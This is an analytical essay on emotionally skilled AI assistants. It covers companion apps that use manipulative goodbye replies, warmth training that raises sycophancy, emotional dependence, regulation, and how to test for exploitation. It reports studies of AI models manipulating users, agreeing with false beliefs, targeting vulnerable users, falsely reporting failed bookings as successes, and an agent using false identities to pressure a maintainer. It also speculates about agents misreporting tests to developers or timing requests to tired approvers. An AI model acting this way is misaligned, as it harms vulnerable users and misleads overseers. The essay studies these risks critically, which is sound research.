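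| Reply to the goodbye | Average time they stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the person's arm and forbids them to leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It asks whether they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for them and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

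Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The abstract reports increases of up to 14 times, but the ratio is that large because people who got a friendly farewell hardly wrote anything afterwards. The most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. Participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no particular reason to leave.

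Curiosity explained much of why people kept chatting after the chatbot hinted at one more thing. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply, because people stayed to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many replied only to be polite.

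Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for months. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but neither is long enough to form a close attachment.

Some of these tactics could drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people one of the replies and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether they would consider giving up the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot said it needed them and 74 after it grabbed their arm. It was 43 after the hint, although people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, was therefore also among the least risky for the company. A model trained to keep people chatting without annoying them would probably end up using similar hints.

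None of this shows that the apps learned these replies from a reward for engagement. Their makers could have instructed them to discourage people from leaving, or the models could be imitating clingy characters from fiction. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of whom may be possessive by design. Chai's developers published a method for training chatbots on engagement in 2023, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five manipulative apps. Training for engagement may therefore not be the main cause of these replies.

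The replies also require very little emotional skill. An app can recognise a goodbye from a list of phrases and send everyone the same hint. Reading feelings would matter more if the app chose between tactics, for example by sending the plea to lonely users and the hint to curious ones.

### Warmth and errors

Training can also make a model treat unhappy users worse even when it doesn't reward the model for users' approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

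The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

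The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models hadn't generally become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers explained only a small part of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

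Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn this too. If so, the extra errors a warmer model makes aren't exploitation, because the model gains nothing from them. But the model could still agree with an anxious user who wrongly says that a loan looks cheap. Users might also give agreeable answers more thumbs-ups, and training on that feedback would then reinforce the habit.

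The tests combined feelings with factual questions, a mix that may be less common in practice. They also didn't measure whether users believed the wrong answers. A friendly model that makes a mistake could do more damage than a cold one if people trust it more, but this experiment can't show that.

### Attachment and emotional dependence

An assistant that reads feelings well could also make people less interested in seeing others, even if everything it says is true. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested this in two experiments published in *Psychology & Marketing*. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes how 167 students imagined feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend that either showed empathy or gave generic replies. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel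 better afterwards, but also less connected to other people. A sense of closeness to the chatbot accounted for both effects.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes the second experiment, which used 350 other students. Some imagined texting the chatbot. Others watched a video and imagined it sitting beside them in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real room. The augmented-reality version strengthened both the expected benefit and the expected loss of interest in other people.

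The earlier headline's claim that chatbots "destroy" social ties goes much too far. The students in these experiments predicted how they would feel, but none of them used a chatbot or lost a friend. They may have been repeating the common idea that people who talk to machines neglect their friends.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of two studies by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that ChatGPT may ease loneliness but also increase dependence. People who used it more tended to be more dependent on it and to socialise less. The studies had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made people withdraw or whether people who were already withdrawing used it more.

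There is a good case that warmth and attachment can help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Someone who is ashamed of her debts may tell a warm assistant about them before she tells anyone else, which could be the first step towards getting help. In *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026) analysed 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people, and concluded that these relationships can both support and harm well-being.

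The results from Flourish also suggest that an app can offer emotional support without pressuring people to stay. Ibrahim and colleagues propose teaching models warmth through examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't shown that this works, but the mistakes in their experiment came from one way of teaching warmth. A developer could reasonably keep the warmth and stop rewarding the model for how long people stay.

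### Rules for companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation and from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or create dependence. It required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and stop promptly when a user asked to leave with a button or keyword.

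The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence so they could intervene in extreme cases. This makes sense as protection, but it requires companies to build the same ability a manipulative product needs.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026 and is much narrower. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law has no general ban on emotional manipulation. An earlier version would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that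 requirement.

A companion that tells an adult there is one more thing it wants to say would therefore probably comply with California's law, as long as it is clearly an AI. It could break the Chinese draft's rule about leaving, even if nobody at the company intended this. The draft's ban on certain design goals would be harder to apply to a model that had learned from users' feedback to create dependence, because its developer could truthfully say that this was never the goal.

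## What would superhuman emotion understanding add to the risk of deception?

A system that reads feelings better than people do would probably be a somewhat better liar, if it had a reason to lie. It is unclear how much better, because emotionally skilled people haven't been more successful liars in experiments, and listeners already believe most ordinary lies. The argument for concern has four steps:

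1. A lie succeeds when it fits what the listener is ready to believe.
2. Reading the listener's doubt, trust and fear helps a liar to fit the lie to her, and to repair it when she begins to doubt.
3. A system that reads these feelings better than people do could therefore deceive more reliably than people do.
4. So if the system has a reason to deceive, the risk grows with its skill.

The most uncertain claim is that reading feelings helps a liar. If it helps a lot, Blackwell's theorem suggests that more accurate reading will help at least as much. But superhuman reading may not help at all if ordinary reading doesn't.

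### What listeners are ready to believe

People tend to believe most of what they hear. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements about whether someone was lying. People were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They typically recognise about 65% of true statements but only about 40% of lies, probably because they tend to assume that others are honest.

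Listeners believe about 65% of truths and 60% of lies. A liar who hid every sign of lying would sound like an honest person and so gain only about five percentage points. To gain more, the liar has to make a false statement more believable than a typical true one, and knowing the listener could help with that.

But a lie can be suited to a listener the liar has never met. In *Will Get Fooled Again* (Baker, Ten Brinke and Porter, 2013), 116 people watched 20 videos of people pleading for the safe return of a missing relative. Half of the pleaders were responsible for the relative's disappearance or murder. These liars couldn't see the viewers or adjust to their doubts, and had to rely on what almost anyone expects of a frightened relative. Even so, viewers who rated themselves as more emotionally intelligent felt more sympathy for the liars.

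An assistant that sells loans could work the same way, by telling every user that most borrowers are glad they consolidated their debts. This lie is plausible whatever the user's mood. Reading emotions would matter more for a lie that only some people would accept, or for a user who already suspects the assistant. Suspicion does affect what people believe. In another game run by Wright and colleagues, players expected lies and judged only 47% of statements to be true.

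### Whether reading feelings helps a liar

*Emotional Intelligence and Deception* (Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how understanding emotions might help people deceive, focusing on lies in negotiations. It proposes that emotionally skilled people can time a lie for when the other side is anxious, and so more willing to take advice, or grateful, and so more willing to trust.

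Some lies also require the liar to watch the listener's reaction. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house both want an early closing date, and the seller realises this. He can pretend to prefer a late date, then agree to the early one in return for a higher price. If he pretends too well, the buyer may give in and accept the late date, which neither of them wants. A seller who reads the buyer's reactions will know when to stop pretending and agree to the early date.

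Gaspar and colleagues also expect emotionally skilled liars to do better after someone catches them, because they can show convincing regret and calm the victim's anger. But in an experiment they cite, trust never fully recovered after a lie, even when the liar apologised, promised to change and then behaved well.

These are all predictions, and the few relevant experiments give them little support. In *Would I lie to you?*, Porter, ten Brinke and colleagues (2011) showed 100 students happy, sad, frightening and disgusting pictures and had them respond with either genuine or faked expressions. They then coded all 365,550 frames of the video. Students with higher trait EI kept up their faked expressions slightly longer (a correlation of .17), but their real feelings showed just as much. With 100 people, a correlation that small is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores any effect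 in the opposite direction.

Gaspar and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that EI makes false displays of emotion more effective. That overstates the result, because students with high EI kept up their false displays for longer, but observers in the room were no worse at spotting them.

Wright and colleagues tested spoken lies in a game with 51 players. In small groups, players took turns arguing for about 20 seconds for either their own opinion or its opposite, while the others judged whether they meant it. The most credible speaker and the best judge each won £50. Players who reported more empathy on questionnaires, or a better understanding of their own feelings, were no better at lying or at catching lies. Good liars did tend to be good at catching lies (a correlation of .35), so the game measured some real skill, but the questionnaires apparently didn't.

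Schatten (2017), in *Deception and its effects on negotiation outcomes*, found no reliable overall effect of lying on negotiation results. Emotional intelligence changed the effect, but the abstract doesn't give the direction.

These experiments aren't strong evidence against the claim either. Porter's and Wright's teams both measured EI with questionnaires rather than ability tests. Their participants also couldn't choose their lies or answer objections. The experiments mostly tested whether people could hide that they were lying, and the meta-analysis suggests that liars gain little from doing so. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* (2021) treats deception as a broader ability that includes understanding what a situation demands and behaving accordingly. Neither experiment gave people much opportunity to do this.

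Reading emotions seems most likely to help a liar repair a lie that is about to fail. As an invented example, suppose a fraud works only if the victim believes five lies in a row, and each has a 60% chance of being believed. The fraud then works about 8% of the time. If the liar could notice doubt early enough to rescue half of the lies that would have failed, each lie would succeed 80% of the time and the whole fraud about 33% of the time, which is about four times as often.

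The calculation exaggerates the gain because it treats the lies as independent, when someone who has believed three lies will probably believe a fourth. Noticing doubt in time should still help a liar more than an honest persuader, because a liar who is caught may lose the victim's trust for good, while an honest persuader whose argument fails can try another.

### What a better reader than any person could do

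Outscoring the average test-taker is the only one of the three meanings of "superhuman" described earlier that is well established, and it is the least useful for deception. A deceptive model mainly has to detect when a user starts to doubt what it just said, and the comparisons between models and people didn't measure that. People often keep such doubts to themselves, and the models in Lv and colleagues' tests did much worse with hidden emotions.

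Models already have a different advantage over human liars, which doesn't depend on reading other people's emotions. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) describe a second version of the game, in which 75 players took an average of 5.5 seconds to start speaking when they lied and 4.1 when they told the truth. The players also reported more guilt and anxiety when lying. A chat assistant doesn't have to take longer to produce a false sentence than a true one, and it doesn't need the part of EI that helps people hide their emotions.

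Text also gives the assistant fewer cues to the user's emotions. Gaspar and colleagues predict that EI will matter less in deception by email than in deception face to face, and suggest that people protect themselves from skilled negotiators by dealing with them in writing. This advice may become less useful if models learn to detect emotion in writing much better than people do. A voice assistant would remove the protection anyway, because it could hear the user hesitate.

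Persuasion often succeeds without any of this, as o3 did with human targets in Moore and colleagues' game. This is another reason to doubt that reading the listener more accurately would add much. The same may be true of deception, but neither that game nor Sabour and colleagues' experiment with hidden aims varied how accurately the model read its listener.

The three-way comparison proposed earlier for persuasion could be adapted to test this. A model would bluff in a game for small prizes, and each player would privately rate their doubt after every message. The model would receive that player's ratings, another player's ratings, or none.

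### A reason to deceive

Emotional skill alone doesn't make people lie. Gaspar and colleagues predict that people high in both EI and Machiavellianism will lie most. They also predict that EI will increase lying in competitive negotiations but reduce it in cooperative ones, where emotionally skilled people feel more empathy and better understand how a lie would damage the relationship. A company can make a conversation competitive without the user noticing, for example by instructing its assistant to favor products that earn the company a commission.

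The number of successful lies is the number attempted multiplied by the share that work. Suppose a model tells 1,000 simple lies in a million conversations, and users believe 60% of them. Perfect skill would raise the number of successful lies from 600 to 1,000. If the model instead lied ten times as often with the same skill, 6,000 would succeed. So for simple lies, how often a model lies matters more than how well it reads people. Skill could raise the success rate by a larger factor for lies that normally fail, such as a long fraud.

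The two numbers aren't independent, though. Gaspar and colleagues draw on a model in which people lie more when they expect to get away with it. Training could have a similar effect on an AI system, even if the system expects nothing, because its lies earn approval only when users believe them. In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, a small model learned this way to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. A system that reads emotions better could succeed with more of its lies during training, and so lie more afterwards.

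In the second lying game, players higher in Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy were no better at lying, but players who considered lying more acceptable were slightly harder to catch. They may lie more in everyday life and so have had more practice. This explanation is speculative, because the correlation was only about .25 and Wright and colleagues didn't measure practice. If it is right, a model that talks to millions of people and learns from the results could get far more practice than any human liar.

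A model may also lie because lying would help it complete its task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that, during a hacking exercise, used false identities to try to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The agent had not been instructed to deceive anyone, and the maintainer refused. Some of the agent's safety filters were switched off, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary products. It also doesn't show that reading feelings makes such attempts more effective.

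### Users and the people who check the system

Deceiving a user takes different knowledge from deceiving the people who check the system. The anxious user talks to the assistant directly, has money at stake and may have nobody to ask. A reviewer at the company usually reads the conversation later, among many others, and can look up whether the loan offer really ended that night. The assistant sees no reaction from the reviewer, so it can't read his feelings. To fool him, it would need to know what he checks for, which depends on his beliefs rather than his mood.

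A lie tailored to one person may also look odd to another. If a user wants help with a letter to her landlord, an invented story about a borrower who lost her home might frighten the user, but a calm reviewer might find it irrelevant to the letter. If the assistant instead exploits the user's fear using only true statements, the reviewer may find nothing wrong.

A model can also mislead users without deceiving its checkers. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target vulnerable users, and it could go unnoticed because public safety tests included no such users. Conversely, a coding assistant could be honest with its users but give its developer a false report about its own tests. That would be more dangerous in the long run, because the developer relies on such reports to protect everyone else.

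Emotion reading matters for oversight when a person has to approve an agent's actions while talking to it. The agent could hold a doubtful request until it notices that the approver is tired or in a hurry. Gaspar and colleagues' advice to deal in writing and keep records applies well here. An approver who reviews a written request and the agent's logs without chatting with the agent gives it far fewer emotional cues to exploit.

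### Using the same skill for defence

A system that recognises fear can also protect people. The anxious user's own assistant could notice that a lender's message has frightened her, point out that its deadline isn't real, and suggest that she wait until morning. Gaspar and colleagues predict that emotional skill will help a liar less when the target is also emotionally skilled. Someone who reads people badly could rely on an assistant for that skill.

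However, someone can read emotions well and still fail to detect lies. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, viewers' total EI scores were unrelated to how well they told honest pleas from deceptive ones, and those who rated themselves as better at perceiving and expressing emotion did worse. They were also overconfident. A summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes the researchers as explaining that viewers combined wrong ideas about the signs of lying with sympathy for the pleaders. An assistant could likewise recognise a display of distress correctly but wrongly take it as genuine.

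The result is limited because the viewers rated their own EI, as Live Science's *Emotionally Intelligent People Are Bad at Spotting Liars* reports. Gaspar and colleagues also doubt that findings about suspected murderers apply to everyday lies.

An ability test gave a more encouraging result. Wojciechowski, Stolarski and Matthews (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence and Mismatching Expressive and Verbal Messages*, had 210 people look at a face and then a sentence, and judge whether the person could have said it honestly. For example, a face might show fear around the eyes but not the mouth, and the sentence might claim that something wasn't scary at all. People with higher EI were better at this. But the faces were computer-generated and nobody was lying, so the experiment tested one skill that might help people catch liars, not whether they could catch them.

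An assistant that reads text could look for a mismatch between the feeling a message is designed to produce and the facts. If a lender writes that an offer ends tonight but sent the same offer last week, the assistant can warn the user without judging whether the lender is sincere. Access to the earlier message would help it more than superhuman emotion reading.

Such warnings also have drawbacks. If few messages are manipulative, even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms, and a user who gets too many will start to ignore the warnings. A fraudster who can use the same assistant could also rewrite a message until the warning disappears. And the user gets this protection only from an assistant that works for her. The lender's assistant may recognise her fear just as accurately, but the lender has no reason to have it warn her about the offer.

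## How can an emotionally skilled assistant be tested for exploitation?

To test an assistant for exploitation, researchers have to give it a reason to act against its users and then measure the outcomes for those users. A score on an EI test can't show whether an assistant exploits people, because it measures ability rather than goals. A good counsellor and a good swindler could earn the same score. A low score wouldn't rule out exploitation either, since sending every customer the same false deadline takes no emotional skill.

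### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

The most thorough test of manipulation so far is probably Akbulut and colleagues' study of Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 crowdworkers in Britain, the United States and India. Each experiment covered public policy, finance or health in one country.

About a third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the hidden goal without those instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest read flip cards with one-sided arguments. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

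In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and decided whether to invest a small extra bonus. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

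The table shows how many of the people who at first opposed the model's or the cards' position ended up supporting it.

| Domain | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

People's decisions about money changed less. In finance, 52% of the people who read cards invested their extra bonus, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the two versions of Gemini. The bonus went into whatever mix of funds the person had chosen, so some of this increase may come from confidence in investing rather than agreement with the model. The differences in donations and supplement trials weren't significant.

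The model did worst in health, where participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics made it less engaging. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often but were more willing to act. A developer who measured only beliefs, or tested only in the West, would have misjudged the effect on Indian participants.

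### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting eight manipulative cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around them
- making the user doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

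Another language model counted the cues, and only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Users see several replies, so their chance of encountering a cue is higher than these rates. If cues were spread at random, at least one would appear in 84% of five-reply conversations with the explicit instructions and in 37% with only the hidden goal.

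The cues were more than three times as common under explicit instructions, but the two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. The rate of changing sides differed by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the extra cues could have had no effect or a moderate one.

The instructions did make a difference in health and finance. In health, 55% of people changed sides with the manipulative version and 41% with the other. In finance, the manipulative version more often strengthened the views of people who already leaned its way (49% against 42%). Nobody counted cues in these conversations, so it isn't clear how much more often the manipulative version used them. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy, which is safer than concluding that manipulative tactics don't work.

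Developers therefore need both measurements, because a model can manipulate people without changing their minds, and it can also persuade them without using any of the eight cues.

### Fear, guilt and blame

The study also compared conversations with and without a particular cue. People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more in conversations where the model maligned another group or made them doubt their surroundings.

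Fear and guilt may backfire, but these correlations could also arise if the model used those tactics mostly on people who were already resisting, as may have happened with guilt in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct the correlations for the number they tested, and they had to revise the published results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

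The definition of a fear appeal covers only dangers that the model exaggerates or makes up, so the result doesn't apply to honest warnings.

### What the study could miss

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls the study's materials the "first empirically validated toolkit" for measuring such manipulation in the real world, but also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution seems more accurate, and the study has further gaps as a test for exploitation.

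The first is that the choices weren't clearly good or bad for the participants. The researchers assigned the model's position, so it pushed some people towards the risky fund and others towards the steady one. Moving a cautious saver into a steady fund may benefit her, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy.

The experiment with real people also had no honest assistant for comparison, since both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, and a conversation may simply persuade people better than cards do. The researchers did test a helpful version in separate simulated conversations, where cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with only a hidden goal and 64.5% for the one with explicit instructions. The latter two rates were more than twice those with real people. Tests with simulated users can apparently rank versions of a model correctly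 while greatly overstating how often they manipulate.

The list of cues leaves out flattery and reassurance, which Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistant used most. The cues are also hard to count. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed only slightly with the judging model (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with laypeople (−0.05). A cue count therefore has the same weakness as an EI test's answer key.

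Averages can also hide exploitation. Williams and colleagues' model learned to mistreat the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. In a group of 500 ordinary participants, 2% would be ten people. Even if the model changed all ten people's minds, the group's result would rise by at most two points, well within the margin of error.

Users' impressions are little help in detecting exploitation. Participants in finance rated from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, and both averaged 3.8.

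### A test with four conditions

The Gemini study did not vary how much the model knew about a user's feelings. The four-way comparison suggested earlier, which varies both that knowledge and the model's goal, would show whether reading feelings makes exploitation worse. It needs an outcome that is plainly good or bad for the user, such as how much money she has left after choosing a loan.

In this invented example, each participant gets £10 to put towards a fictional debt and keeps what is left. The table shows the average amount kept.

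| Assistant's goal | State withheld | State shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the user | £7.00 | £7.60 | +£0.60 |
| Against the user | £5.00 | £4.10 | −£0.90 |

The comparison is a difference of differences:

*D = (against, shown − against, withheld) − (for, shown − for, withheld)*

D measures the interaction between skill and motive in pounds. Here D = (4.10 − 5.00) − (7.60 − 7.00) = −£1.50, because knowing the user's state widened the gap between the helpful and the exploitative assistant from £2.00 to £3.50.

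Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect the extra information has regardless of the assistant's goal. Suppose a note about the user's mood makes every conversation longer, so users get tired and make worse choices, losing 30p each. The exploitative assistant's users would lose 30p when it had the note, which looks like exploitation. But the helpful assistant's users would lose the same amount, so D would be zero.

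D isn't enough by itself, though. It would also be −£1.50 if reading feelings earned the helpful assistant's users an extra £1.50 and made no difference to the exploitative assistant's users. That would be a good result, so researchers should report both rows.

The hardest part is withholding the user's emotional state from the assistant. If a user writes that she is frightened, the model has that information whether or not the researchers add a note. A model that infers emotion from text very well might gain nothing from the note, so the test would find no effect in the model that needs monitoring. One solution is to have a second program rewrite the user's messages in a neutral tone before the assistant sees them, and compare its responses with those to the original messages. Some participants' assistants should also be given another person's emotional state, as in the persuasion experiment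 proposed earlier.

Such a test needs a lot of people. If the amounts that individuals keep have a standard deviation of £3, researchers would need about 125 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a D of £1.50, and about 1,130 in each for a D of 50p. Detecting a difference of differences takes four times as many people in total as detecting an equally large difference between two groups.

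No published experiment appears to have combined all these parts, although several have some of them.

| Experiment | Varied what the model knew about the user | Varied whether its goal was good for the user | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Yes (heart rate and pupils) | No | Opinions |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes (a profile) | Yes | Beliefs |
| Sabour and colleagues | No | Yes | Imagined choices |
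| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | Beliefs and small payments |

Shen and colleagues' experiment comes closest, and its averages are enough to calculate D. With a profile, people moved 0.7 points further towards harmful aims and 2.4 points further towards helpful ones. If movement towards a harmful aim counts as a loss, D is −0.7 − 2.4, or −3.1 points on a 100-point scale. Blackwell's theorem would lead us to expect a negative D, but the effect of the profiles wasn't significant.

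### What developers test before release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation, as a possible severe risk, to the framework it uses to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative told Axios that the new tests would include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over its interactions. The change must also be reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

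Gemini 3 Pro reached neither Google DeepMind's critical capability level for harmful manipulation nor the company's separate alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was better at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is a weak safeguard if developers rely on it much, because small increases can add up. Five models in a row could each change the minds of 3 percentage points more people than the last, for a total increase of 15 points, without any single increase being significant.

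The threshold is designed for severe harm, not for what might happen to the anxious user. One overpriced loan falls far short of it, and even thousands might not count. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to do harm. An assistant that learned from users' ratings to exploit lonely people wouldn't fit that category well, because nobody intended the exploitation. The 2026 version introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. A similar threshold for manipulation would make sense.

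OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, including limits on political campaigning. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which check whether a model's replies encourage unhealthy attachment. Emotional reliance is closer to the anxious user's problem than mass persuasion is. But the tests score replies, so they measure the model's propensity to encourage attachment and can't show how the replies affect users.

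xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, together with weapons and cybersecurity. It assesses malicious use and loss of control separately, as matters of how the model behaves. That is a reasonable way to treat the ability to manipulate, but exploitation depends on behaviour as well as capability. A developer who files manipulation only under capabilities may never check how often a model manipulates ordinary users unprompted.

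### What European law requires a test to show

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

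A count of manipulative cues is evidence only that the assistant used a manipulative technique. The Act's first ban also requires that the technique lead a person to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and showing this requires a comparison group. That group should talk to an honest assistant. If it were given cards instead, it would be unclear whether the technique or the conversation itself had changed people's minds. The Act covers effects as well as aims, so a company whose model accidentally learned to exploit people couldn't rely on its good intentions.

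The second ban covers lasting circumstances better than passing moods. The Act's introductory text gives extreme poverty as an example of an economic situation that makes people vulnerable. A user in serious debt might qualify, but one who is anxious tonight probably wouldn't. If the assistant simply quotes the anxious user a higher rate because of her worry, the first ban might not apply either, since it is hard to point to a manipulative technique. A test for the second ban would have to include people in the situations it names, who may be rare among crowdworkers.

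Significant harm is the hardest part to test because experiments have ethical limits. Akbulut and colleagues used small losses as an indicator, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Researchers could also have participants choose between realistic loan contracts for a small reward, then calculate what each contract would have cost them in real life.

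The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, it focuses on manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, rather than on cases such as an assistant manipulating one user over a loan.

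The Code does set a useful standard for the tests themselves, which is that results should follow from the experiment's design, carry over to real use and be reproducible by others. The Gemini study does well on reproducibility because Google DeepMind released its materials, but less well on carrying over to real use because it used fictional funds and single text conversations. King writes that the company plans to study audio, video and images, as well as models that can take actions.

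### Showing users the tactics

Testing before release can't catch everything, so some researchers want to warn users during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that labels manipulative replies. After the chatbot's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a manipulative reply shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and explains how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it may serve.

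One study tested an interface that displays labels on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim in every conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it, a 78% reduction. People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their intention to follow its advice fell by less than their trust did.

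Disclosure did more here than in the virtual-reality experiment, probably because the labels told people which replies to doubt and why.

However, the experiment can't show that the detailed labels caused the difference, because every participant with the interface also saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice alone might have made them more sceptical, or less willing to admit that they had changed their minds. A third group with only the notice would have helped to separate the two effects. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so we don't know whether people would reject good advice too if the interface wrongly labelled it.

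Many people went along with the chatbot despite the labels. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged its motives. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its aim, but this correlation doesn't prove that resisting protected anyone.

The interface isn't ready for real products because it took its labels from the chatbot's plan, which listed the tactics before each reply was written. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but this failed. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (kappa between .35 and .49), and a language model hardly agreed with them (between .01 and .11). A lender has no reason to share its assistant's plan, so an interface that protects the anxious user would have to identify tactics from the text alone.
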